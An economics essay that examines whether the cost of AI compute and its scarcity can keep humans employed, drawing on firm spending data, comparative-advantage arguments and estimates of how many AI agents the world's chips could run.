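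The effect could be smaller, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The estimated gain is about 14 per cent under one of the study's stricter methods, though with weak statistical support. That would still be more than the 5 per cent needed.

These sums leave out the work of checking the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that the company reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But the study couldn't measure how much the extra code was worth.

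The benefit looks much smaller further along the production process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and software releases by 30 per cent.

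For an employee paid $16,000 a month, the rise in commits would justify spending up to $28,800 a month on AI, while the rise in releases would justify only $4,800. Spending at the top 1 per cent of Ramp's firms falls between these two amounts. Releases are closer than commits to what customers pay for, but counting them misses improvements in their size or quality. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

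They attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production with equal weights, that gives

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. With an unlimited amount of code, it would rise by only 26 per cent. At that point, the firm would gain almost nothing from more tokens and a good deal from more reviewers, unless AI could take over the reviewing too.

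### How firms control the cost

Spending limits are the simplest response. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber's limit applies separately to each tool, so an employee can spend $1,500 on Claude Code and another $1,500 on Cursor. The 100-step agent job priced earlier costs $11.52 with Claude Fable 5.2 and caching, so $1,500 would cover about 130 of them, or six each working day. According to Huxiu, the travel company Priceline has also limited some teams, and Microsoft withdrew developers' Claude Code licences six months after providing them.

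Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Uber also improved its use of cached prompts, changed the default model setting and showed engineers what their AI use cost per hour. Naga said the cost per token fell while the number of employees using the most advanced tools quadrupled, but didn't say whether Uber's total computing use rose or fell.

Other firms told Ramp they had made cheaper models the company-wide default. At list prices, a firm that moved 80 per cent of its output tokens from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol would cut its average price from $50 to $18 per million, if Sol used the same number of tokens for the work. Firms can also lower a model's reasoning effort, which on OckBench cut GPT-5.5's cost by about two-thirds with a small loss of accuracy. Ramp's data don't show how many firms do this.

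Customers seem less reluctant than they first did to pay for the best model when a cheaper one will do. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that Claude Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month, and called this an upper bound on what they would pay. That claim now looks too strong, because the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5 per cent of token spending in October, slightly more than in September.

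The average price that businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41 per cent between March and September, partly because developers cut their prices. Total spending has still risen. In the week ending 23 October, firms in Ramp's token data used 37 per cent more tokens than four weeks earlier and spent 9 per cent more.

### Has the cost of AI kept people in work?

There are few, if any, well-documented cases of a firm rehiring people because AI was too expensive to run. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, cut support staff in favour of AI, then took back some customer service workers in 2025 because of problems with service quality. Uber and Microsoft responded to high bills by restricting AI tools. When the AI bill is a small fraction of pay, a firm can save money more easily by using fewer tokens than by returning the work to people.

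*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms. Those that spent heavily on AI increased their number of employees by about 10 per cent in the two years after adopting it, while those that spent less showed no clear change. Heavy spending started at only about $30 per employee a month, so the price of AI can hardly explain why these firms kept people. Their growth may also have had causes other than AI, since firms that adopted it were already growing faster than others.

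High costs can also protect jobs by discouraging an employer from automating a task in the first place, so there is no rehiring to report. Svanberg and colleagues studied this in 2024 for computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. For each task, they estimated the cost of building a good enough system and compared it with the wages the system would save. In one example, a bakery with five bakers could use a camera to check its ingredients. Checking takes about 6 per cent of the bakers' time, so the system would save about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to build and run.

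Only 23 per cent of the wages paid for vision tasks went to work that was worth automating at the time. (Fortune describes this as 23 per cent of roles.) The main obstacle was the fixed cost of building a system for each task, which a small business couldn't spread over enough work. A general language model removes much of that obstacle, because its developer pays for the training and a small business can buy a few cents' worth of tokens. The employer's decision then depends more on the cost of each use and of checking the results. OpenAI's GDPval compared those costs for a sample of office tasks, but it didn't estimate what share of all wages goes to work that a language model could do more cheaply.

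## Could people keep work that AI does better?

People could keep work that AI does better if there were too little AI to do everything worth doing. An AI system that writes letters ten times as fast as a person may be more valuable doing research, and each letter a person writes leaves it more time for research. This argument relies on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. It doesn't show how much people would earn.

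### From Ricardo to Smith

The British economist David Ricardo made the argument about countries in 1817, in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of a longer book. In Ricardo's example, Portugal needs fewer workers than England to make either wine or cloth:

| | Workers needed for the wine | Workers needed for the cloth | Wine given up to make the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 120 | 100 | 0.83 |
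| Portugal | 80 | 90 | 1.13 |

Portugal is better at making both, but England gives up less wine to make cloth than Portugal does, so England has the comparative advantage in cloth. If the countries trade the cloth for the wine, England's 100 clothmakers obtain wine that would have taken 120 workers to make at home, and Portugal's 80 winemakers obtain cloth that would have taken 90.

The economics writer Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, describes a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

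1. AI may come to do every task better than any person.
2. At any given time, the supply of AI is limited by something that doesn't limit people. AI needs compute, and human brains and muscles don't.
3. There is enough valuable work to keep all of the AI busy, so giving it one task means taking it off another.
4. AI's lead over people is larger at some tasks than at others.
5. Therefore, total output is higher if people do some of the tasks where AI's lead is smallest, and someone can profit by paying them to do so.

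Smith puts most weight on compute, the limit that applies only to AI. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example in which a fixed amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000, and the doctor has to find other work worth less than $200.

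Smith concluded only that it was possible, "perhaps even likely", that people would keep well-paid jobs. Many readers took this as a promise, so when reposting the essay in 2026, Smith added an introduction to stress that the outcome depends on whether something limits AI without limiting people.

### Why the slower writer gets the letters

Suppose that AI and people can both do research, worth $10 a unit, or write letters:

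| | Research in an hour | Letters in an hour | Research given up per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, using one compute-hour | 100 units ($1,000) | 50 | $20 |
| Person | 1 unit ($10) | 5 | $2 |

AI is ten times as fast as people at writing letters and a hundred times as fast at research. If customers want 500 letters, and there are 10 compute-hours and 100 hours of human work, AI could write all the letters while people produce $1,000 of research. If people write the 500 letters instead, AI could produce $10,000 of research.

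Someone who controls the AI would pay up to $20 to avoid using it for a letter. A person who writes five letters an hour can therefore earn up to $100:

highest hourly pay = value of a compute-hour × (letters per human hour / letters per compute-hour)

A person would want at least $10 an hour, because research pays that much.

### Gains from trade, but no particular wage

Comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides gain from trade at any wage between $10 and $100 an hour. The actual wage depends on how many letters customers want. If they want more than people can write, AI has to write the rest, so a letter costs $20 and people earn $100 an hour. If customers want only 50 letters, people can write them in ten hours and spend the other 90 on research at $10 an hour. Competition for the letter-writing then pushes its pay down to $10 an hour too.

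The number of jobs isn't guaranteed either. With a minimum wage of $15 an hour, nobody could hire people to do research worth $10 an hour, and 90 of the 100 hours of work would disappear.

Critics of Smith's argument mostly accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, by Charles Dillon, points out that the theorem shows who should do each task to maximise output, but not what anyone gets paid. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that workers could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of their current wages. In a model by Restrepo (2025), wages approach the opportunity cost of the compute needed to do the same work in the long run, which is the $100 upper limit in the letters example. Workers would benefit from this only if the compute stays valuable.

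### Two ways for AI to be expensive

The physical cost of a compute-hour is the cost of supplying it, including chips, buildings and electricity. If this is $3, the physical cost of an AI-written letter is 6 cents, while its opportunity cost is still $20. Smith's main point is that better chips and cheaper power reduce the physical cost but not necessarily the opportunity cost.

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might find a cure for cancer or provide a tutor for every student on earth. With too little compute, he said in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge*, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize".

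A company that wants AI to write letters pays this opportunity cost through the market price of compute. If researchers will pay $1,000 for a compute-hour, the company has to pay that much too.

A simpler argument that people will keep working is that AI will cost more per task than a person. This can be true even if anyone can buy as many chips as they want, as long as each task uses enough of them. It stops being true once the physical cost of doing the task with AI falls below what a person is paid to do it. Comparative advantage can protect work even when that physical cost is close to zero, but only while compute is scarce.

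Reasoning at length strengthens both arguments because each task uses more compute. Suppose a letter takes 60 times as much compute because the model thinks before writing. Its physical cost rises from 6 cents to $3.60, more than the $3 it would cost to have a person paid $15 an hour write it. If compute is scarce and a compute-hour is worth $1,000, the letter's opportunity cost rises from $20 to $1,200. Few customers would pay that, so people would write any letters that were worth writing.

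The effect on comparative advantage is weaker if AI needs to reason longer about everything. If letters and research both take 60 times as much compute, using AI to write a letter still means giving up two units of research. But the same chips now do a sixtieth as much work, so the supply of AI runs out sooner. Research probably becomes more valuable because there is less of it.

Neither argument seems to show that people would keep much of the work that AI can already do reliably. The 3 per cent cost ratio from the reanalysis of METR's data was based on market prices, which already reflect how scarce compute is.

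### Can't we just build more AI?

Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, put this objection to Smith by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why a planner who cared only about material wealth would spend anything on keeping people alive and working when the same resources could go into "fabs fabs fabs" (chip factories). He accepted that compute is limited at any given moment, but argued that over time the best investment would be to raise the limit.

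Smith replied that comparative advantage needs a limit specific to AI, and that whether one will last "depends on technological considerations". Smith had suggested Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a possible limit. Newman asked why the world wouldn't build more previous-generation factories if the newest kind became too expensive, and Smith agreed that it would.

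In the letters example, if another compute-hour costs $3 to supply and earns $1,000, investors will keep building. As they add compute, they use up the most valuable research projects, so the last compute-hour is worth less. If nothing stops them, the opportunity cost of a compute-hour eventually falls towards the $3 it costs to supply. AI still gives up two units of research for every letter, so people keep their comparative advantage, but the most they can earn from letters falls from $100 an hour to 30 cents.

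*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) makes a related point with a formal model. Even when the stock of compute is fixed, its owners keep earning a scarcity premium only if users reach the limit.

Ricardo's theory of trade depends on a similar condition, that capital and workers can't move freely between countries. If they could, he wrote, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. In his example, England keeps its cloth industry because investors are reluctant to send their money abroad. Investors don't seem reluctant to put money into compute, judging by the size of Anthropic's commitments.

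Smith answers that demand will grow along with supply. More AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the value of AI's best uses rises. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) makes a similar prediction: "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing." Demand may well grow this way, but comparative advantage does not guarantee it. Growing demand keeps wages up only if it grows at least as fast as the amount of work that the available computing can do.

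Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* offers a historical precedent for Smith's side. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport brought less-skilled workers into competition with vastly more people who were better than them at everything. Their incomes rose anyway, because skilled people have limited time and gain from trading with others. The precedent is less reassuring if a factory can produce skilled workers by the million, because a skilled person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and then has needs that employ other people.

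### How much is the last bit of compute worth?

Kevin Drum, a political blogger, objected that AI might eventually do all human work with a tiny fraction of the world's compute. *Will AI take all the jobs?* quotes him as doubting that everyone would keep working just because "that last 0.01% of compute power could be put to better use". He thought even a 1 per cent improvement in GDP would not persuade people to.

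Smith's essay replies to such arguments that using AI for one thing still means not using it for another, however much AI there is. This is true as long as all the AI is in use, and even a small fraction of compute can be worth a lot to the people whose work it replaces. Suppose 100 of a million compute-hours, or 0.01 per cent, could write all 5,000 letters that people write in 1,000 hours. If the last units of research are still worth $10 each, those 100 compute-hours could instead produce $100,000 of research. That is enough to pay the letter-writers $100 an hour, which they could accept without caring about GDP.

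Drum's objection is stronger if the last units of research are worth much less than the first. At 1 cent a unit, the 100 compute-hours would produce only $100 of research, so the letter-writers could earn at most 10 cents an hour. At that price, hardly anyone would bother to hire a person, and an AI owner might leave some chips idle rather than look for a better use for them. Smith's argument requires even the least valuable use of AI to remain valuable, and examples of its best uses, such as curing diseases, don't show that it will.

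Drum also made the political argument that a very rich society would not choose drudgery for slightly more output. That might be true of a society that could support everyone without work, but people without other income would still have to take whatever work was available.

### Quality and the cost of explaining

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman raised other objections that don't depend on how much AI there is. The first is that people's work may be worse as well as slower. A patient would prefer the surgeon with the higher success rate, and a delivery company wouldn't give its van to a person if AI drove more safely. The theory is about how much each worker produces, but a careless worker can also ruin something valuable.

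A reader replied under the essay that AI would be too expensive for such jobs, because its owners could earn enormous sums by using it to develop fusion power or cure diseases. This argument holds only if that research is worth more than human mistakes would cost. If a letter written by a person has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5,000 mistake that AI would avoid, the expected loss is $50, which is more than the $20 of research AI could do instead of writing the letter. People would therefore be more likely to keep work in which mistakes are cheap or easy to catch.

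Newman's other concern was overhead. AI might finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person, even before counting the time needed to find someone and agree on a price. In the letters example, AI needs 72 seconds to write a letter. Giving the letter to a person saves $20 of research but costs at least $2 in pay, and the remaining $18 is worth 65 seconds of AI time. If explaining the letter and checking the result takes more than 65 seconds, AI should write it.

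This objection gets stronger as AI gets faster. If AI became ten times as fast at both letters and research, and research still sold for $10 a unit, the 65 seconds would shrink to 6.5. Long reasoning weakens the objection, because a task on which a model would spend 30,000 tokens leaves much more room for a 500-token explanation than one it could finish in 500.

People could also be good at coordination. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which workers differ in competence and in their ability to coordinate with others, and finds that people can earn more than a far more competent AI if their advantage in coordination is valuable enough. In one simulation, AI's competence triples while its coordination stays poor. The human coordinators move into AI teams and keep their jobs, but the people whose strength was productive work, who outnumber them ten to one, leave employment.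 Wages fall for both groups.

Newman also doubted that people could change jobs quickly enough, and Smith shares this worry. If AI took over medicine for ten years before compute became too valuable to use on patients, the medical schools might no longer be there to train new doctors.

### Work that doesn't divide neatly

People can take over the tasks where AI's lead is smallest only if those tasks can be separated from the rest of a job. This is sometimes easy. A 2026 Econlib article gives the example of radiologists, who could leave routine scans to AI and spend their time on patients and treatment decisions. In other jobs, handing work back and forth between people and AI costs more than it saves.

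Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps. If AI does one step, a person has to check the result and have AI try again until it succeeds. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one, although the whole chain fails if any step fails. One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Human time to do it | Human time to check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected checking time |
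|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 units of human time in total. But if AI does all three, the chain succeeds 26 per cent of the time, and the person spends an average of only 15.6 units checking the final result. AI should therefore do the second step, even though that step, considered alone, takes much less human time when a person does it.

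Demirer and colleagues' model treats AI as free to use. They say that adding a charge would not change the forces the model describes, but it could still change who does the work. The chain takes an average of 3.9 attempts, or nearly 12 AI steps, compared with 1.1 if AI does only the third step. If the time units are minutes and the person costs $60 an hour, the chain is cheaper only while each AI step costs less than about $1.90. An AI model that reasons at length could cost more than that on a difficult step, so expensive inference would help the person keep the first two steps.

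People can also keep a step because of the steps next to it. In another example, AI does two of four steps fairly well, but not well enough to justify checking either one separately. If the two steps are next to each other, AI should do both. If a difficult step comes between them, people should do all four.

Some evidence suggests that real jobs follow this pattern. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Claude with lists of the steps in business processes and occupations. When they compared similar steps, AI was more likely to do the ones next to other steps it did. They used a language model to order the tasks in each occupation, but AI's steps also grouped together in the business processes, which practitioners had put in order.

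### Competing for land and energy

People don't use compute, but they need food, housing and energy, which take some of the same resources as data centres. The economist David Ricardo described a similar problem in the chapter on machinery that he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In his example, a farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would produce more if it went to horses. The switch benefits the farmer but may not benefit the men.

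Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) gives a numerical example of a similar case. Twenty men on a farm produce enough to support themselves and six others, who make things for the farmer. Horses that eat as much as eight men can do the work of ten. If they replace ten of the farmhands, the farm still produces enough for 26 people, but the horses eat eight people's share. The remaining 18 shares support the ten farmhands who are left and eight people making things for the farmer, so he gains two workers while the farm supports eight fewer people. Senior thought such changes were causing much of the distress in Ireland at the time, but expected them to be beneficial in the end.

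A version of the letters example shows why comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. Suppose the land and energy that support a person for each hour of work could instead supply one more compute-hour. The letters written in that hour free up $100 of research, while the extra compute-hour would produce $1,000. Both sides still gain from trading, but the owner of a data centre can outbid the person for the land and energy. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues on similar grounds that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to live on.

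Smith acknowledges the danger with the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but still lost their jobs to motor vehicles, because they took up city land and human effort that had become more valuable elsewhere. He gives two reasons why people might avoid the same fate. First, if chips are the main bottleneck, more land and energy won't produce much more AI, so AI's owners have less reason to bid for them. Second, governments are unlikely to let AI starve people. Newman responded that the second reason relies on politics, so economics alone no longer guarantees that people will have work.

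By the end of their correspondence, Newman and Smith broadly agreed that people should have plenty of work if AI stays scarce, either because of some natural limit or because governments restrict the energy that data centres use. Governments could also share out the wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources, in which case people might not need jobs. Smith added that even without these limits or policies, people would stay valuable if they kept some skills that AI lacked. Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit.

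In the 2026 repost, Smith moved closer to Newman's emphasis, writing that the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", not that it will take every job. Smith now presents the essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres, though not necessarily a fixed cap. Such a limit would protect human work by keeping AI scarce, but society would lose whatever the additional AI could have produced. In the letters example, that is up to $1,000 of research for every compute-hour.

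## How much work can the available computing do?

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run enough agents to work more hours than all US knowledge workers combined. Comparative advantage protects human pay only while compute is scarce, so human pay depends partly on whether there will be enough valuable work to keep that many agents busy.

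Estimates like this one rest on a single division:

AI workers running at once = inference compute available / compute per worker

The compute per worker is the number of tokens the work takes multiplied by the operations needed for each token. If a model reasons ten times as long about everything, the same chips can run a tenth as many workers. If a new model needs a third as many operations per token, the chips can run three times as many.

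### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated the number at about 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, counting chips of all kinds by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and used 44 per cent of that capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. Running at 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, these chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic was about 20 trillion, and the median of the combined estimate was 19 trillion.

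Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens a person's working day is worth, in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 80 million people.
- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

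A digital worker in this estimate means eight hours of human work a day on tasks the model can already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs also include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do. The second method seems more useful for reasoning models because it counts the tokens a model actually uses, but it relies only on software tasks.

The table starts from 2.5 million tokens per working day, near the middle of the METR-based range, and changes one thing at a time.

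| | Tokens produced per day | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 19 trillion | 2.5 million | 7.6 million |
| Reasoning five times as long | 19 trillion | 12.5 million | 1.5 million |
| A third of the compute per token | 57 trillion | 2.5 million | 22.8 million |
| Both | 57 trillion | 12.5 million | 4.6 million |

### The same sum with newer data

OpenAI's compute has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025. It also reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research (including training) in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The last column below assumes that all five developers used half their chips for inference, and keeps the earlier estimate's ratio of about 15 digital workers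 per H100-equivalent.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4 million |

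Forecasts of data-centre power suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about four times as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents, enough for around 50 million digital workers if half of that compute is used to run models. Scaling up the original range gives between 3 million and 2 billion workers, so the newer chip data do little to reduce the uncertainty.

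This calculation also assumes that today's models need as much compute per working day as GPT-5 did. They may need more if they are larger or reason for longer. On the other hand, H100-equivalents measure arithmetic rather than memory, and Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents has grown faster than arithmetic capacity.

Li and Bye avoid some of these problems by starting from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. They used these projections to estimate how many chips the industry could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports their result as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models.

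Here an agent is one continuously running session of a model. It runs 168 hours a week, the same number of hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents based on Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures assume the chips do nothing else. If only 20 per cent of the compute served customers, a share Li and Bye call conservative, the frontier agents would work as many hours as 28 to 144 million full-time employees. An hour of an agent's work may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

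*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a far lower figure of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. Each of its AI workers produces 57.6 million output tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per working day, which is close to the figure used above. But one of its methods starts from AI companies' revenue of about $90 billion a year, so it measures the work customers were already paying for, which is less than the chips could have done.

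### What long contexts do to the total

These totals fall sharply when agents keep a long history in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled the output of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In this scenario, each request produced 1,000 tokens of output. The last column is again based on 2.5 million tokens per working day.

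| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 690 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 210 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 17 million |

Output falls 40-fold when prompts are 16 times as long, so whether compute is scarce depends on what people use it for. With short prompts, these chips could have served all the world's AI traffic at the time, even running a model this large. But they would have struggled with the longest prompts to meet demand from the world's software engineers if the daily AI users among them had used it as heavily as staff at Apple and Meta.

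### Are supply and rental prices rising?

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as a year earlier, and data centres had perhaps 12 to 16 million of them running. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

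The growth so far is close to what forecasters expected. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. If the two started out equal, demand after a year would be almost three times the supply. Efficiency gains of about threefold a year, like those Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better models and software, would close that gap if they didn't also create new demand, but they probably do, since cheaper tokens make more uses worthwhile. Epoch AI warns that its measures of demand are rough, partly because they mix tokens from small and large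 models.

Rental prices for AI chips rose in early 2026. By May, Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price had risen by about 30 per cent, and thought that buying by Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Prices from later in the year come from different measures, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable change for the whole year. In late November, the implied price of a B200 was rising while that of the newer B300 was falling. An H100 cost $2.95 an hour, compared with the $2 that Erdil assumed in 2025. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and a chip that old would normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so its price suggests that compute was still scarce.

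### How quickly can supply respond?

Chip production can jump within months if the factories and parts are ready. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second. It shipped about 65 per cent more chips, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful design.

The supply of memory takes longer to expand. Manufacturers are building new plants, but these were not yet running in June, and Samsung expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory*.

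Agents further strain the available computing because their long histories fill the cache. On OpenRouter, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, according to Downing's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026).

Developers can build even the largest data centres on empty land in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Linford (2026) reports in *China built an AI campus's first phase* that the company Envision finished the first 120 megawatts of a campus in Inner Mongolia within a year, at about a fifth of the American cost.

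Supplying a data center with electricity can take longer than constructing the building, because new power plants and grid connections often take several years. OpenAI nevertheless tripled its power capacity in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Better chips also provide more computing per gigawatt. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold that year, so each gigawatt supported over 40 per cent more computing.

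Money may become the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once they can no longer do that, growing fourfold a year would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

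### A shortage or a permanent limit?

This evidence suggests that the shortage will last at least through 2027, when there may still be too few new memory plants. AI's scarcity could protect human work indefinitely only if compute stayed expensive after suppliers had time to increase production.

Slower growth in spending would not be enough to keep compute expensive. If annual spending on chips stayed flat while chips kept becoming about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, their historical rate, companies would buy about nine times as much compute over five years as in the first year alone. Even if every chip wore out after a few years, the total compute in use would eventually grow by 30 per cent a year.

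There could also be too much compute. Li and Bye calculate that, at current prices, using 20 per cent of the chips shipped through 2027 to serve customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. If demand doesn't grow faster than that, prices will have to fall or many of the chips will go unused.

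The best economic case for lasting scarcity is that demand will keep outgrowing supply, as Smith expects. At least one developer is betting on strong demand: Anthropic has signed capacity contracts, some of which run into the 2040s. But demand can't grow at its recent rate for long in an economy of today's size. Two more years of fivefold growth after 2027 would take developers' revenue to $25 trillion, about a fifth of what the world now produces. AI might enlarge the economy enough to support that revenue, but a much richer economy could also afford to build far more chips.

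Governments could impose a lasting limit on computing capacity, whatever happens to demand. Belgium recently halted work on a nearly finished Google data centre after its permit was revoked (Linford, 2026, *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI*). Before the American elections in November, nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres, and ten of the 13 states that together have 70 per cent of the capacity planned for 2028 were about to elect governors (Linford, 2026, *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*).

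A pause in one state mostly moves construction elsewhere. A national limit in the United States would matter much more, because 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone there since 2022. Even then, companies could build in other countries, so a permanent limit would probably require an international agreement.

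## What would that work pay?

Where AI can do the work, an hour of human labour can't earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace it. In the letters example, a person produces five letters an hour, and AI needs a tenth of a compute-hour to produce the same five. The person can therefore earn at most $100 an hour when a compute-hour is worth $1,000, and at most $1 when it is worth $10.

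### The ceiling on pay

In general,

highest hourly pay = p × α

where p is the price of a compute-hour and α is the number of compute-hours AI needs for the work a person does in an hour. Cheaper compute lowers the ceiling, and so does a more efficient model, while longer reasoning raises it. If AI needed 60 times as much compute per letter, α would rise from 0.1 to 6, and the ceiling at $10 a compute-hour would rise from $1 to $60. The writer would earn that much only if enough customers wanted letters at $12 each.

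The ceiling applies to individual tasks rather than whole jobs. If AI costs 3 per cent as much as an engineer, as in the reanalysis of METR's data, then the ceiling on pay for software tasks that AI can complete is $3.60 an hour for an engineer who earns $120. Engineers still earn far more than that, probably because employers also need them for work that AI can't do reliably, including checking what AI has done. Someone who can do several kinds of work will pick the best-paid one, so the ceiling on their pay depends on the most compute-intensive work that they can do and someone wants.

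### If compute is the only other scarce resource

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, built this ceiling into a model of a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, even if some of it would cost too much to be worthwhile. The model assumes that:

- the compute needed for each kind of work eventually settles at a fixed, finite amount
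- total compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound
- on any given task, an hour of human work and α hours of compute are interchangeable
- doubling both people and compute doubles output, so nothing else is scarce
- markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn what they add to output.

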